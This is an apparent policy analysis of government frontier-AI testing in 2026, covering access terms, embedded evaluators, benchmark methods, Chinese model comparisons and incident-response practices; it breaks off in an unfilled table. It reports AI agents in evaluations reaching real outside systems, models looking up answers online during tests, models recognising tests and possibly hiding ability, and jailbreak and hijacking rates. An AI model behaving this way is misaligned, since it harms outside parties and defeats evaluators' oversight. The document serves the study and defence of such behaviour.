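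Cybersecurity Dive reported that Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, welcomed the arrangement and argued that companies could not carry out national security tests alone. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, wanted CAISI to publish what it was testing for as well as the names of its partners. His request is reasonable because a company can fully comply with an access agreement and still learn little if the tests address the wrong threat.

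### How Britain gets its models

UK AISI also relies on companies' goodwill, which it has mostly built one company at a time, often alongside joint research. It tested the two Astra models without their cyber safeguards, and its access to them was at least as good as the access CAISI describes as common.

A developer that gives both governments access to its model has to support two sets of testers, often in the last weeks before a launch. The two institutes have sometimes worked together, most recently on Kimi K3, and doing so more often would reduce the burden on developers. They would still need separate tests for anything that either government keeps secret from the other.

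### What fits into 30 days

Under the voluntary framework in Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, the government can have access to a covered frontier model for "up to 30 days" before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners. The period ends when those partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer could offer five days and still be within the order's terms.

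The rejected draft of May 2026 allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note from a Washington lobbying firm. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), a legal analysis, calls the cut to 30 days the most significant change in the final version and a compromise between the administration's security and anti-regulation factions.

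Thirty days is enough to run tests that already exist. UK AISI estimated one to two weeks for a light round of automated tests, including quality checks and a report, and SecureBio examined GPT-5.5 in eight days. Long cyber tests also fit if the government can do several runs at once. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours on Zero Energy, so ten runs would take almost 18 days one after another, or about two days in parallel. The testers could then report a problem by the halfway point and check the developer's fix before the thirty days end.

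The period is too short to build a new test. Zero Energy took five months to make, and the laboratory trial with novices ran for eight weeks. The draft's 90 days would have been enough for the novices' sessions, but probably not for recruiting them and analysing the results as well. With 14 days, testers would have had little time for anything beyond the automated tests.

Practical problems could also take up much of the month. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They needed six days over three visits and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. A developer and an agency could avoid some of these problems by practising the transfer with an older model.

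Someone also has to decide that a model is covered before the 30 days can begin, so the NSA may need to test an earlier version first. The order doesn't require the developer to ask again if later training pushes the model over the threshold.

The Congressional Research Service also warns that major developers might decline to take part, and that those that do may face searching questions about their training data and model design. It adds that collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in government systems would make those systems more attractive to hackers. The order sets conditions on access that cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and disclosure. But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret in September 2026, so outsiders could not see how the administration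 had put those conditions into practice.

### Who counts as a trusted partner

Trusted partners are organisations that receive a covered model after the government but before everyone else. The purpose is to let defenders, especially those who run critical infrastructure, find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. Anthropic was already doing something similar with Mythos. On the day the president signed the order, it announced it was expanding access from roughly 50 organisations to 200, according to Mondaq.

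The partners' early use also serves as a test, because a bank's security team may notice problems that would not appear on a simulated network. But each additional partner is another place the model could leak from.

The order lets developers and the government choose the partners together but sets no criteria for the choice. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warning that this could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The worry has some basis, since the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax limits on certain military uses of its models, and Anthropic sued. There is no evidence that officials have used the choice of partners in this way, but without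 public criteria a rejected company would struggle to tell whether they had.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST consult the directors of the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria based on an organisation's function. For example, a company might qualify because it runs part of the electricity grid or maintains software that most hospitals use. The criteria could start with the operators that the order elsewhere says need better cyber tools, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

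Criteria based on function alone would not be enough, because a small water company might qualify but have nobody who could use the model or keep it secure. The criteria would also need a minimum standard of security, and perhaps an offer of help for those who cannot meet it. Officials could still apply published criteria unfairly. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a rejected company could not use it to sue, but it could at least point to the criterion it had met. Publishing the criteria seems a clear improvement with few drawbacks, since describing who needs protection reveals almost nothing about the classified tests.

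### The NSA wants "all the models"

The NSA's deputy director said in August 2026 that his agency wanted access to all the models. DiMolfetta explains that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running it inside a government system or receiving it to test the security of classified networks. Using the company's service would let analysts work with a product but would not necessarily give testers an unreleased version or one without safeguards.

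The NSA is a customer for AI models as well as a tester of them. Parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 during the June export-control dispute, so it has good reason to want several suppliers and copies it can run itself.

A developer might lend the NSA a model for a safety test but refuse to let the agency use it for hacking. The order refers to conditions on "use", so an agreement could separate testing from hacking. If the framework does not clearly separate them, the NSA's demand for new tools could make developers more reluctant to volunteer for testing.

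### Open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, testers can download the model, retrain it to remove its refusals and run it on a classified network without asking or telling the developer. A small university group has the same access to the model as the NSA, although it may not be able to afford the computers that the largest models require.

The disadvantage is that the assessment comes after the model's release. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, according to NIST, and CAISI published its assessment on 17 July. By then anyone could have had a copy for a month, though a warning could still help defenders prepare.

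A government needs the developer's cooperation to test an open-weight model before its release, as it does with a closed model. Chinese companies have little reason to cooperate with the NSA. Sometimes a developer sells access to a model before publishing the weights, so testers can examine it as customers. UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 while Moonshot was still planning to release its weights. The White House left open-weight models out of the voluntary programme, so their American developers have no agreed route for early cyber testing under the order, though CAISI's agreements could provide one.

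### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, two developers promised outside evaluators much more access than they usually get. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged the same. Later that month, leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a promise of independent evaluation but no explanation of how it should work.

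More than 200 researchers signed an open letter in which evaluators set out their own minimum conditions: broad access, control over their findings and protection from retaliation. According to The Indian Express, Reuters then learned that, as late as 5 October, OpenAI and Anthropic had been seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. OpenAI replied that it did not want approval rights over whole reports, and Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions.

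Anthropic's first substantial arrangement followed on 15 October, when the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR was starting to receive employee-like access. OpenAI named four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator and company | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Six staff with company computers, office space and internal systems; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
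| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | A narrow review |
| Faculty, part of Accenture, at Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Still at an early stage |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
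| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and researchers |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models with raw reasoning |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Embedded researchers, whose findings are mainly for OpenAI's own staff |

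Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

METR's access at Anthropic comes closest to the September promise. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR's six staff have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, the highest of three tiers. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, although Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's access after the review.

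Faculty's position is more awkward. Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, Faculty's parent company, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. The open letter asked that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower than Altman's pledge. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff may take part and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce can report what it asked for and whether OpenAI refused. Transluce is taking no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and a place to work.

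Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none could read its internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo's terms require it to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who makes contact but is not on an approved list, which could easily discourage an employee with bad news. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

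Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI for its choice of evaluators and for acting without being legally required to, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. That is a fair judgement of the first phase. The follow-up that Transluce and OpenAI intend for early 2027, with broader access, will be a better guide to whether OpenAI means to honour the commitment.

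Of these projects, only SecureBio's is clearly about weapons. Most of the others examine whether models behave as their developers want. They could help governments indirectly, for example by checking whether a company's monitoring would catch misuse. NIST's announcements do not mention CAISI having comparable access to developers' staff or training records, so a non-profit may now understand Anthropic's internal practices better than the government does.

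### Testing when neither side will show its secrets

Some of these disputes arise because developers don't want to hand over their models and governments don't want to hand over their test questions. On 27 March 2026, CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for this problem, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). They plan to study how to run tests when the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential. NIST mentions national security as one reason for confidentiality, but its examples of what the research might help measure are effects on the workforce and productivity.

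OpenMined had already tried the idea in a pilot with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot, which used a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read.

1. UK AISI and Anthropic each put their secret material on their own server, along with an invented version in the same format.
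2. A researcher wrote the test using only the invented versions, then submitted the code with rules about what it could use and who would see the output.
3. Both organisations reviewed and approved the code. They could also check a signed record from the hardware, which confirmed that the enclave was running the software they expected.
4. The real model and questions travelled to the enclave in encrypted form, and the test ran there.
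5. The enclave sent the results to the approved recipient, then erased what remained and shut down.

In place of real secrets, the pilot used GPT-2, which is an old public model, and five rows from a public biology dataset. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everybody on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, so people spent nearly all the time agreeing on what to run.

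That could become a serious burden in real testing, where evaluators revise their prompts and tools many times to bring out a model's ability. Twenty revisions at 27 minutes each would take nine hours of everyone's time. Approving a general set of permitted changes in advance would help, but it would also give a careless or dishonest tester more opportunity to extract secret information.

A developer would normally insist on hiding the model's design from the researcher, but the pilot did not do this. Trask and colleagues also warn that large models need many processors, and that the timing of messages between those processors might leak information. Both sides must trust whoever verifies the hardware, which in the pilot meant Microsoft and NVIDIA.

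Test results can also reveal secrets. If the government receives the model's full answers, it learns something about the model, and if the developer receives them, it can often guess the questions. Returning only a score protects both sides better but hides why the model failed. Enclaves therefore look most useful for fixed question sets that software can mark, and least useful for the exploratory work that experts do by hand. Nuclear evaluations would probably still need a government facility, because encryption does not remove the legal restrictions on where Restricted Data can go.

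## Running the tests and comparing them with outside results

A model can score differently when a tester gives it the same tasks twice. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a margin of 0.9 points. In the joint assessment of Kimi K3, which CAISI and UK AISI first published on 23 July 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 24% on the same benchmark. Neither institute explained the difference. The difference is small, but governments often draw conclusions from gaps of a few points, so they need to know what besides the model can change a score.

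### What moves a score

The simplest cause of differences in scores is the wording of the prompt. For mathematics questions, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower. A fall from 95% to 90% cuts the odds of a correct answer from 19:1 to 9:1. On CAISI's capability scale, where 400 points mean a tenfold change in the odds, the model would lose 130 points.

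CAISI probably used this prompt only for GLM-5.2, since the mathematics scores it lists for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro match those it published two months earlier. Following the developer's advice is a good way to bring out a model's full ability. The comparison is slightly unfair if a better prompt would also have raised the other models' scores, but those were already above 95% and had little room to improve.

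In longer tasks, the software around the model also affects the results. CAISI uses a standard agent from Inspect, in which the model reasons about its next step, uses a tool, reads the result and repeats the cycle. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of repairing real software, tend to be lower than other evaluators', and thinks the likely reasons are its prompts, agent software and token limits.

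Token limits are hard to compare because testers count tokens differently. An agent rereads much of its earlier work at each step, so its input adds up quickly. CAISI uses a weighted count that adds all output tokens, 23% of unique input tokens and 2% of total input tokens. Suppose a model writes 300,000 tokens and reads 500,000 unique ones, but rereading brings its total input to 20 million. CAISI would count 815,000 tokens, which is within its limit of one million for a hacking task. A plain count would be 20.3 million. UK AISI's limit of 100 million tokens on "The Last Ones" may therefore allow much less than a hundred times as much work as CAISI's limit.

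The right limit depends on what the tester wants to know. To compare two models, the tester should give them the same software and limits, as CAISI tries to do. To find out what a skilled attacker could do with one model, the tester should adapt the software to that model and keep raising the limit until the score stops rising. A government that uses the first kind of test to judge what an attacker could do will probably underestimate the danger.

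The number of attempts can even change which of two models looks better. Suppose one model always solves the same half of the tasks and never the others, while a second has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt. With one attempt per task, both average 50%. With ten, the first model still solves half the tasks, but the second solves almost all of them. An attacker who can keep trying would prefer the second model, and a report that gave only the average would not show this difference.

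### What a report has to state

The GLM-5.2 report is a good example of disclosure, because CAISI answered most of the questions another tester would ask.

| What another tester needs to know | What CAISI disclosed |
|---|---|
| Version of the model | A compressed version, which Z.ai itself seems to offer to users |
| How CAISI ran it | On its own cloud servers, with the developer's recommended settings |
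| Safeguards | For the ability tests, American models ran without the filters around them, but every model kept its trained refusals |
| Software and prompts | Inspect's standard agent, and the full text of the mathematics prompt |
| Limits | One million weighted tokens per task on two benchmarks, 500,000 on a third and 300 messages on ExploitBench |
| Tasks and scoring | What each benchmark contains, whether it is public and how CAISI calculated the score |
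| Checks for faults | CAISI reproduced Z.ai's own scores on two public benchmarks |

The last check is especially useful with an open-weight model. If testers cannot reproduce the developer's score on a public benchmark, they may have set the model up badly, which would make their private results doubtful too.

The most important omission is the number of attempts per task, which another tester would need to repeat the work. CAISI does give margins of error for its ability scores. Trained refusals, which can hide a model's ability, are a smaller problem. GLM-5.2 never refused in a separate check on ten ExploitBench tasks. If refusals lowered any scores on that benchmark, they probably lowered the American models' scores, and the true gap would be slightly wider than CAISI measured.

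Outsiders who know these details still cannot repeat a private test, but they can judge whether the conditions were reasonable. Another government agency could also run the test for them.

### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. The table covers five of these evaluations.

| Models and date of publication | Tests | Comparison models | Main result |
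|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | 19 benchmarks, public and private | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Eight ability benchmarks and a censorship test | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss, three DeepSeek models | The most capable Chinese model so far, but behind the American leaders |
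| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Nine ability benchmarks, two of them not public | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Nine ability benchmarks, one of them not public, and private tests of security and safeguards | Mainly Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Similar to GPT-5.2 overall and Opus 4.6 in cyber |
| Kimi K3, July 2026, with UK AISI | ExploitBench and "The Last Ones" | Leading American cyber models, GLM-5.2 | Above GLM-5.2, well below the American leaders |

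The first evaluation covered security as well as ability. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI built some of the private tests with universities and other federal agencies. One test measured how easily malicious instructions could divert AI agents from their users' tasks in a simulated environment. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as those running on leading American models. With a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

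Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The security results support a narrower warning that businesses should not let these DeepSeek models read untrusted material and act on it without extra protection. The same warning would apply to an equally vulnerable model from any country.

CAISI has reported findings favorable to Chinese models, which is some evidence that it isn't biased against them. Readers may suspect such bias because CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American industry. In 2025, it found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, but by May 2026 it had found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. In July, it reported that none of the publicly available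 hijacking attacks it tried had worked on GLM-5.2. It published that assessment after the reported halt to its publications, which Senator Budd's office (2026) had asked the White House to reconsider.

CAISI's summaries can be less balanced than its data. For example, CAISI described Kimi K2 Thinking as only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. Both models scored 40% on Cybench, but Kimi scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, another cyber benchmark, compared with DeepSeek's 36.7%. Kimi also narrowly beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests. These results are in the full table of scores that CAISI published.

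The language of a test can change its results. In CAISI's censorship test, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese but only 7% when asked in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of the problem.

### The disagreement over DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. But CAISI (2026) judged it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

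| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32%, partly estimated | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language), not public | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles), not public | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
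| Three mathematics tests | 96–97% | 92–95% | 96–100% |

V4 Pro was close to Opus 4.6, or ahead of it, on everything except the first three benchmarks, which DeepSeek's report did not feature. Two of those three are private, so public questions in V4 Pro's training data may have inflated its other scores. But V4 Pro also did badly on the third, CTF-Archive, which is public, so it may instead be worse at abstract puzzles and long practical tasks than at exam questions. Testing it on a private set of exam questions would help settle this, because if it did as well on those as on the public ones, leaked answers would be an unlikely explanation.

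CAISI says it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance and did not select them based on results. That rules out the most obvious bias DeepSeek's supporters could allege, which is that CAISI chose tests that made the model look weak. The weighting is still open to dispute, because CAISI gives equal weight to five fields, so the abstract puzzles count for as much as all three mathematics tests combined.

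The cyber score is weaker evidence than the others because CAISI ran only part of the hacking benchmark on V4 Pro and estimated the full score statistically from the difficulty of the tasks it did run. This is a reasonable way to save time, but it gives limited support for a finding about cyber ability, the field where the government most needs a reliable answer.

### What the Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 comparisons leave open

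Kimi K3's results drew a different criticism in online discussion. One user argued that K3 needs an unusually large number of tokens, so the token limit on "The Last Ones" might have stopped it before it reached its best score. Another replied that the comparison was fair because all the leading models benefit from more tokens. Both could be right, since equal limits are fair for ranking the models, but K3's result may still understate what a patient attacker could achieve with it. UK AISI has acknowledged that its set-up probably slightly underestimates the maximum ability of open-weight models.

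K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. These averages don't measure ability on an even scale, because the later stages take longer and need more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out. K3's place on CAISI's overall cyber scale is also uncertain because it depends on the 41 tasks in ExploitBench. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited the tests the two institutes could run.

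The comparison of GLM-5.2's safeguards with those of American models should be read cautiously for a different reason. CAISI tested the American models as the public receives them, with the companies' filters on, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without adding filters. It did not test the service that Z.ai runs for customers. This is the right comparison for somebody worried about an attacker with a private copy of GLM-5.2. A business planning to buy Z.ai's service would need a separate test, since that service might have better protection.

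### How far behind are Chinese and open models?

Most of the leading open-weight models in mid-2026 were Chinese, so evaluators measuring how far open-weight models or Chinese models trailed the frontier were studying much the same models. Even so, in May 2026 Epoch AI estimated a lag of about four months, while CAISI estimated about eight.

| Estimate | Subject | Main evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
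| CAISI, May 2026 | Chinese models, all fields | Nine benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro, two of them not public | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | An index combining many benchmarks, mostly public | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all fields | Nine current benchmarks, one of them not public | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | ExploitBench and CTF-Archive, with two older benchmarks in the statistical model | About 4 months |
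| UK AISI, July 2026 | Leading open models, cyber | 70 cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |

Random error in CAISI's scores is too small to explain this difference. CAISI scored V4 Pro at 800 points, plus or minus 28, and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. If V4 Pro matched GPT-5, as CAISI concluded, the American frontier had gained about 460 points in roughly eight months, or nearly 60 a month. At that rate, 28 points is only about two weeks of progress.

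The choice of tests matters far more. DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks implied a lag of two months, Epoch AI's mostly public collection implied four, and CAISI's set, which includes private tests, implied eight. One would expect this pattern if Chinese models do relatively well on public benchmarks, either because answers leaked or because their developers concentrate on the kinds of task those benchmarks contain. But the three estimates also differ in the fields they cover and how they combine scores, so the pattern does not prove this.

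CAISI changed its tests between May and July. The 15 benchmarks in its overall comparison for GLM-5.2 did not include ARC-AGI-2 or any other test of abstract reasoning, which had been one of V4 Pro's weakest areas. GLM-5.2 may have been closer to the frontier than V4 Pro, but the change of tests could account for some of the apparent narrowing of the gap from eight months to six. CAISI could check this by recalculating V4 Pro's position without the abstract reasoning tests.

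CAISI and UK AISI used different tasks in their cyber evaluations, so their rough agreement is more convincing than either result alone. But both used the Inspect software and ran agents in similar ways, which could lead both to underestimate a model that needs to be run differently.

Other figures that look comparable measure the gap in score rather than in time. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* describes a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis of LiveBench, a public benchmark, in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. A gap in score can shrink as the leaders approach the top of the scale, even if the Chinese developers take as long as before to reach each level.

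Rankings have a similar weakness. In July, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world for general ability, while it was well behind the leaders in the governments' cyber tests. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that it had fallen to ninth by September as other companies released new models. Its rank fell even though the model had not become any worse, and the rank did not measure how far ahead the other eight were.

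Later estimates also need care. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported in November that Epoch AI had found a gap of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. A gap between two particular models does not necessarily mean that the general gap had widened from four months. The article also mentions Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months for open-weight models, and projects that tighter controls on chips and on copying from American models could increase the lag to nine months.

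Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, while commentators have kept describing them as catching up. A constant lag can give that impression because people notice the match more than the delay if a Chinese model equals a famous American one eight months after the American model's release.

The cyber estimates are the most relevant for a government deciding how quickly to prepare its defences, and it would be sensible to plan on the shorter ones. If the lag stays near four months, defenders have about that long before anyone can download a model with the cyber abilities of today's best closed models. Waiting for the estimates to agree would use up much of that time.

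### Tests that reached real systems

A cyber evaluation often combines weak safeguards, hacking tools and an instruction to attack, which is dangerous if the model can reach the outside world. Several tests went beyond their intended bounds in 2026. UK AISI's case involved 122 runs with live internet access, and Irregular ran others as a contractor for Meta and Google.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 incidents during training or evaluation that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half affected outside parties, including Australia's Medicare portal. The co-founder's own count is over 80, but nobody seems to have checked it independently, and Mitiga has a commercial interest in the problem.

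Anthropic mainly blamed its test software and operational failures. A misunderstanding with its evaluation partner had left test machines connected to the internet, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. In such a case, the people who ran the test are chiefly responsible, because the model had false information about where it was. The organisation that builds the test network should check that it is disconnected from the internet before the first run. A developer that supplies a model with reduced safeguards should ask to see the result of that check. When a government institute builds its own network, it has the primary duty to check it and should show the developer the result without waiting to be asked.

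Some developers were also slow to confirm incidents or tell those affected. According to TechRadar, Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May, and OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach there. People who do not know about a breach cannot change their passwords or look for further damage.

### The practices of 16 October 2026

NIST, the NSA and CISA responded with ten voluntary practices for managing such incidents. CAISI helped to write them, drawing on its own experience of running secure tests, according to ExecutiveGov. They are aimed particularly at organisations that train or evaluate unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains. The National Law Review groups them into five stages, which ask the following of an evaluator:

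1. Before a run, limit the agent's access to what the task needs. Allow connections only to approved addresses, through a monitored gateway, and assume that the agent will find mistakes in the set-up. Test the controls, bring in outside auditors, and start only if senior leaders accept the remaining risk.
2. During the run, monitor the model, the software around it, the machine and the network. Place "canaries", which raise an alarm if an agent goes where it should not, and keep the monitoring system out of the agent's reach.
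3. If something goes wrong, stop the agent automatically, pause similar ones and preserve the evidence. Have people verify the important facts, and use models from a different family to cross-check them.
4. Before restarting, rebuild the system from a clean copy and confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.
5. Tell the people affected, meet any legal duty to report, and share details voluntarily with CAISI and the NSA. Inform the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

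Strict limits on network access may lower a model's score, because an agent often does better when it can download tools or look things up. Evaluators can partly make up for this by copying the necessary tools and reference material onto the closed network. They should report the restriction with the result, since another tester who allowed more access might get a higher score.

Contractors need to split some of these duties with the developer. For example, under the practices, organisations should preserve a model's weights when an investigation requires them, but an outside evaluator usually doesn't have the weights. The contract should specify who keeps each kind of record and who can stop a run without waiting for permission.

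The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant "uninstructed" actions that break the limits set by its operator. This definition fits an agent that abandons its task and attacks an unrelated company. It less clearly fits an agent that follows an instruction to attack what its operator wrongly believes is a simulation. An evaluator might decide that such an attack was instructed and therefore fell outside the voluntary reporting request. It would be safer to report any test that reaches an outside system, whatever the agent's instructions, because the damage to the outsider is the same.

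No agency can penalise an evaluator just for ignoring the practices. The National Law Review expects them to become a standard for judging whether an organisation acted reasonably, so they could still matter in a lawsuit. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans for a group in which organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents would discuss incidents. The group could help contractors avoid repeating competitors' mistakes, if members are willing to disclose them.

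## Keeping the tests current

A test that separates strong models from weak ones may be of little use a few months later. UK AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy test, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute: "it was solved the first time we used it". An agency therefore needs a way to notice when a test has stopped working, and money to replace it.

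### Four ways a test goes stale

The most familiar problem is saturation, when models score so high that a test can no longer distinguish between them. Scores cluster near the top, and their margins of error put no useful upper limit on what the best model can do. UK AISI's suite of self-contained cyber tasks had reached this point by May 2026. UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so the suite could not measure the limit of the model's ability.

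Testers who record time and cost can keep comparing models for a while after success rates on a test level off. On Zero Energy, the newer Astra model typically took about a third as long as its predecessor and cost well under half as much.

Contamination inflates scores by giving a model access to the answers. A model that learned the answers in training will usually do better on public tasks than on private ones of the same kind and difficulty. A model can also get answers during the test, which CAISI calls solution contamination. In late 2025, CAISI searched the records of its past evaluations and found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a Cybench challenge with help from solutions posted online, and one case in which the older model o3 had done so. Agents had also found one answer that was accidentally included in a configuration file.

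Using newer tasks does not stop a model with internet access from looking up solutions published after its training ended. Evidence of this in the transcripts includes a search for the name of the challenge and a correct answer with no working before it.

A test can also measure an attack that no longer matters. Zero Energy's computers had only the security updates available before September 2026, Help Net Security reported, so by December a model might have got in through a flaw that careful companies had already fixed. In biology, a task about getting past DNA suppliers' checks loses much of its value once the suppliers change those checks. Models' scores can keep rising on an outdated attack, so it takes people who follow real attackers and defenders to notice that a test is out of date. Peter Haigh of the NCSC advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably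 out of date, and the same caution should apply to tests designed around the threats of 2025.

Finally, a model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. It might hide some of its ability or, assuming nobody will get hurt, help with a request it would refuse from a real user. Zero Energy gives a model many clues, because it has no real users and none of the old, forgotten equipment found on most companies' networks. The clearest sign of recognition is reasoning that mentions a test or simulation, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. A better check is to run the same task in two forms, one plainly artificial and one with realistic names, files and clutter. If the results differ by more than chance, a likely reason is that the model recognised the test.

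In a mild example from CAISI's records, GPT-5 searched for "HTB", letters from the format of the secret answer, while reading online solutions to a Cybench challenge, so it had identified the task as a competition puzzle. All 14 models in one comparison tried at least once to guess an answer from the wording of a challenge, but no guess was right. Such recognition does little harm in an ability test if the model still tries to succeed. It is more serious in a test of safeguards, where the tester wants to know how the model treats a real user.

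### How long a set of tasks lasts

Testers can estimate when a set of tasks will saturate. UK AISI tracks the length of task, in expert time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. If that length grows at a steady rate, the useful life of the set is

life = *D* × log₂(*L* ÷ *M*)

where *D* is the doubling time, *L* is the length of the longest task and *M* is the length that models manage now. The logarithm counts the doublings needed to get from *M* to *L*.

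If a test set has tasks of up to 16 hours and models can manage two-hour tasks, the length they can manage must double three times to reach the longest tasks. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated the doubling time at eight months, which would keep the set useful for 24 months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, which would reduce that to about 14 months.

The revised estimate did not depend much on any one model. When UK AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which would keep the test in this example useful for 12 to 15 months. METR's results on software tasks implied a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both of UK AISI's trends. In May, UK AISI could not tell whether these two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, so even 14 months is probably too long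 an estimate.

| Longest task | Length models manage now | Life if doubling takes 8 months | Life if doubling takes 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
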